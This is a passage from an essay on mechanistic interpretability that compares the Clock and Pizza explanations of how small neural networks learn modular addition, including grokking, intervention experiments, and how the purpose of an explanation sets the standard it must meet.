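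They also made interventions that could have refuted the formula. Removing any one key frequency from the scores made the network perform considerably worse, while removing any other frequency did not. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the network's error fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

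These results also suggest that the formula is hard to vary. Removing a frequency worsens the fit, and adding a sixth makes the formula longer without noticeably improving the fit. The network's representation of its input does contain a sixth frequency, but the later stages hardly use it.

The formula was also fruitful. During training, the network first memorised the pairs it had seen. It suddenly learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 passes through those pairs, a jump researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues derived the formula from the finished network, then used it to examine earlier versions. They found that the circular method had been building up gradually since about pass 1,400, long before the jump, though they still couldn't predict when a jump would come.

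The two proposals lead to different verdicts on another explanation of the same jump. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and the general method, which is more efficient. Their account predicted two new effects, which experiments confirmed, so it is very fruitful. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it as an example of an explanation that doesn't refer to real entities, because efficiency is a hypothesised quantity. By their rules, it isn't a valid mechanistic explanation. Under the guidelines, one can say it answers a different question, about when the network learns to add rather than how.

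The full list of weights is the least readable of the three. The layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights, roughly 18 for every possible pair of inputs, so a table of all the answers would be much shorter. But the list, together with the rule for running the network, also predicts the effect of every intervention, which the table can't do.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count the full record of a network's computation as a valid explanation, though a poor one. It is long and isn't hard to vary, since one can usually change a single weight slightly without changing the network's performance. They also deny that it is fruitful. This is fair for the record of a single run, but a list of weights gives the right answer for pairs that nobody has tried, so it is very fruitful by their own definition. The list is also certainly true of the network, so its lack of simplicity can't be a sign that it is false.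 Simplicity matters here because people have to use the explanation. This brings their proposal closer to the fifth guideline than they suggest.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied similar networks that add modulo 59. They called Nanda's method the Clock. In a network with a simplified form of attention, they found another method, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. They called this one the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as the edge.

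With modulus 5, 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2. The midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of 252 degrees, and the other two midpoints lie in the opposite direction, at 72 degrees, so all three are on one line through the centre. Doubling either angle and removing any whole turns gives 144 degrees, the position of 2. The network approximates this doubling by combining absolute values, so it does not need to multiply its inputs.

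But the midpoints aren't equally far from the centre, and the ones near the centre produce weaker scores. The Pizza's score is the Clock's multiplied by |cos(π(a − b)/5)|, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

| Sum | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0 + 2 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

The sentence about the circle is true of both methods, since both place the numbers on a circle and read the answer off their positions. But the methods have different formulas, so Zhong's team could test which one fitted. When they restricted the averaging network to one of its circles, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75 per cent.

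Both networks answered every pair correctly before the researchers interfered with them, and nobody could have predicted from the sentence how their results would then differ. With only one circle, the averaging network was right for 32.8 per cent of pairs and failed completely at certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With three circles, the averaging network was right for 91.4 per cent of pairs and the other for 100 per cent.

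The sentence is false for many other networks. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong's team trained passed a strict test for circles, as did around a tenth of the networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

### Whether the two methods are really different

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, each remainder narrows it to a group of candidates, and only 10 is in both groups.

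This can't work exactly for 59 or 113, which are prime. But each circle still narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on that circle, and the right answer is in every group. The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks of several designs.

Most of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They examined one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. If the attention in the Clock network had already added the angles, the numbers entering its neurons should have traced a circle. Instead, they formed a filled disc of midpoints, as in the Pizza network,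 and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

This challenges Nanda's account of the steps more than the formula for the scores. The network may produce the right cosines without multiplying coordinates the way Nanda described. But the disc alone doesn't show that the two kinds of network work identically from start to finish, because Zhong's networks responded differently to the loss of circles.

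Some later publications don't reflect this dispute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still gives trigonometric identities as the method these networks learn. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues as part of its evidence, although most of their networks failed the test for circles. Where there is a circle, the dispute has weakened the sentence less than the multiplication step, mainly because the sentence is less specific.

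### What the explanation is for

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what it is for. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". For networks that add, it is fairly easy to see how the purpose changes the standard.

"It adds modulo 113" is better for forecasting ordinary behaviour than the sentence, the formula or the weights, because it is shorter and predicts nearly every answer. It would be no use for forecasting what happens after someone removes part of the network, which requires an account of the steps the network takes.

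To help an engineer repair a fault, an explanation must describe the network's steps correctly. Suppose an engineer compresses an averaging network until it has one circle left, and it starts to make mistakes. The Pizza formula shows that the mistakes come from pairs of numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is almost at the centre. An engineer who thought the network used the Clock method would have no reason to look at these pairs. The Pizza formula also suggests adding a second circle with twice the spacing. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, but if each hour takes up 60 degrees instead of 30, they land in the same place. Zhong's team found extra circles of this kind in the averaging network.

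One can check a safety claim, such as that the network never gives a wrong answer, by running the network on all 12,769 pairs. With a modulus of a million there would be a trillion pairs, and an explanation could shorten the check, as it does in compact proofs. However, a formula that accounts for 95 per cent of the variation would not be enough. If somebody tampered with the network so that it answered one pair wrongly, the formula would fit almost as well as before, because that pair would be less than 0.01 per cent of the inputs. Whoever checks the claim has to know what the rest of the weights can do.

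A teacher may reasonably choose the explanation that is least faithful to the network. Pupils learning modular addition can follow the clock and use it to solve new problems, even if no trained network adds that way. In a class on how neural networks compute, the same explanation might be false, and the teacher would need to mention the Pizza algorithm.

### Whether every explanation then passes

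If the standard depends on the purpose, it may seem that one can defend any explanation by finding a purpose that it serves.

But a purpose only determines which questions an explanation has to answer and how precisely, and the answers still have to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep their four conditions for validity whatever the purpose, and Colaço and colleagues require a model to be accurate about every feature the modeller attributes to the target.

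Someone who only wants the answers from Nanda's network could harmlessly believe that it looks them up in a memorised table. This explanation is still false of the fully trained network, because it saw only 30 per cent of the pairs in training and a table of those would have left it guessing on the rest. Early in training, however, the network did rely on memorising. Whether the explanation is true depends on the stage of training it describes, not on the purpose it is used for.

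The objection is right that researchers can choose the purpose or the precision after seeing the results, and this is a real danger. A formula that accounts for 95 per cent of the variation passes if the threshold is 90 per cent and fails if it is 99. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the choice of how to measure precision depends on the researcher's values. The obvious remedy is to state the purpose and the threshold before testing, and to test each claim about function separately, as Šekrst and Geld require.

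Researchers can also make an explanation pass by describing the network more abstractly. "It adds modulo 59" is true of the Clock, the Pizza and the networks with no circle, so at that level they all use the same method. The abstract description by McCracken and colleagues is more useful because it led to a prediction about the number of frequencies that their experiments could have disproved.
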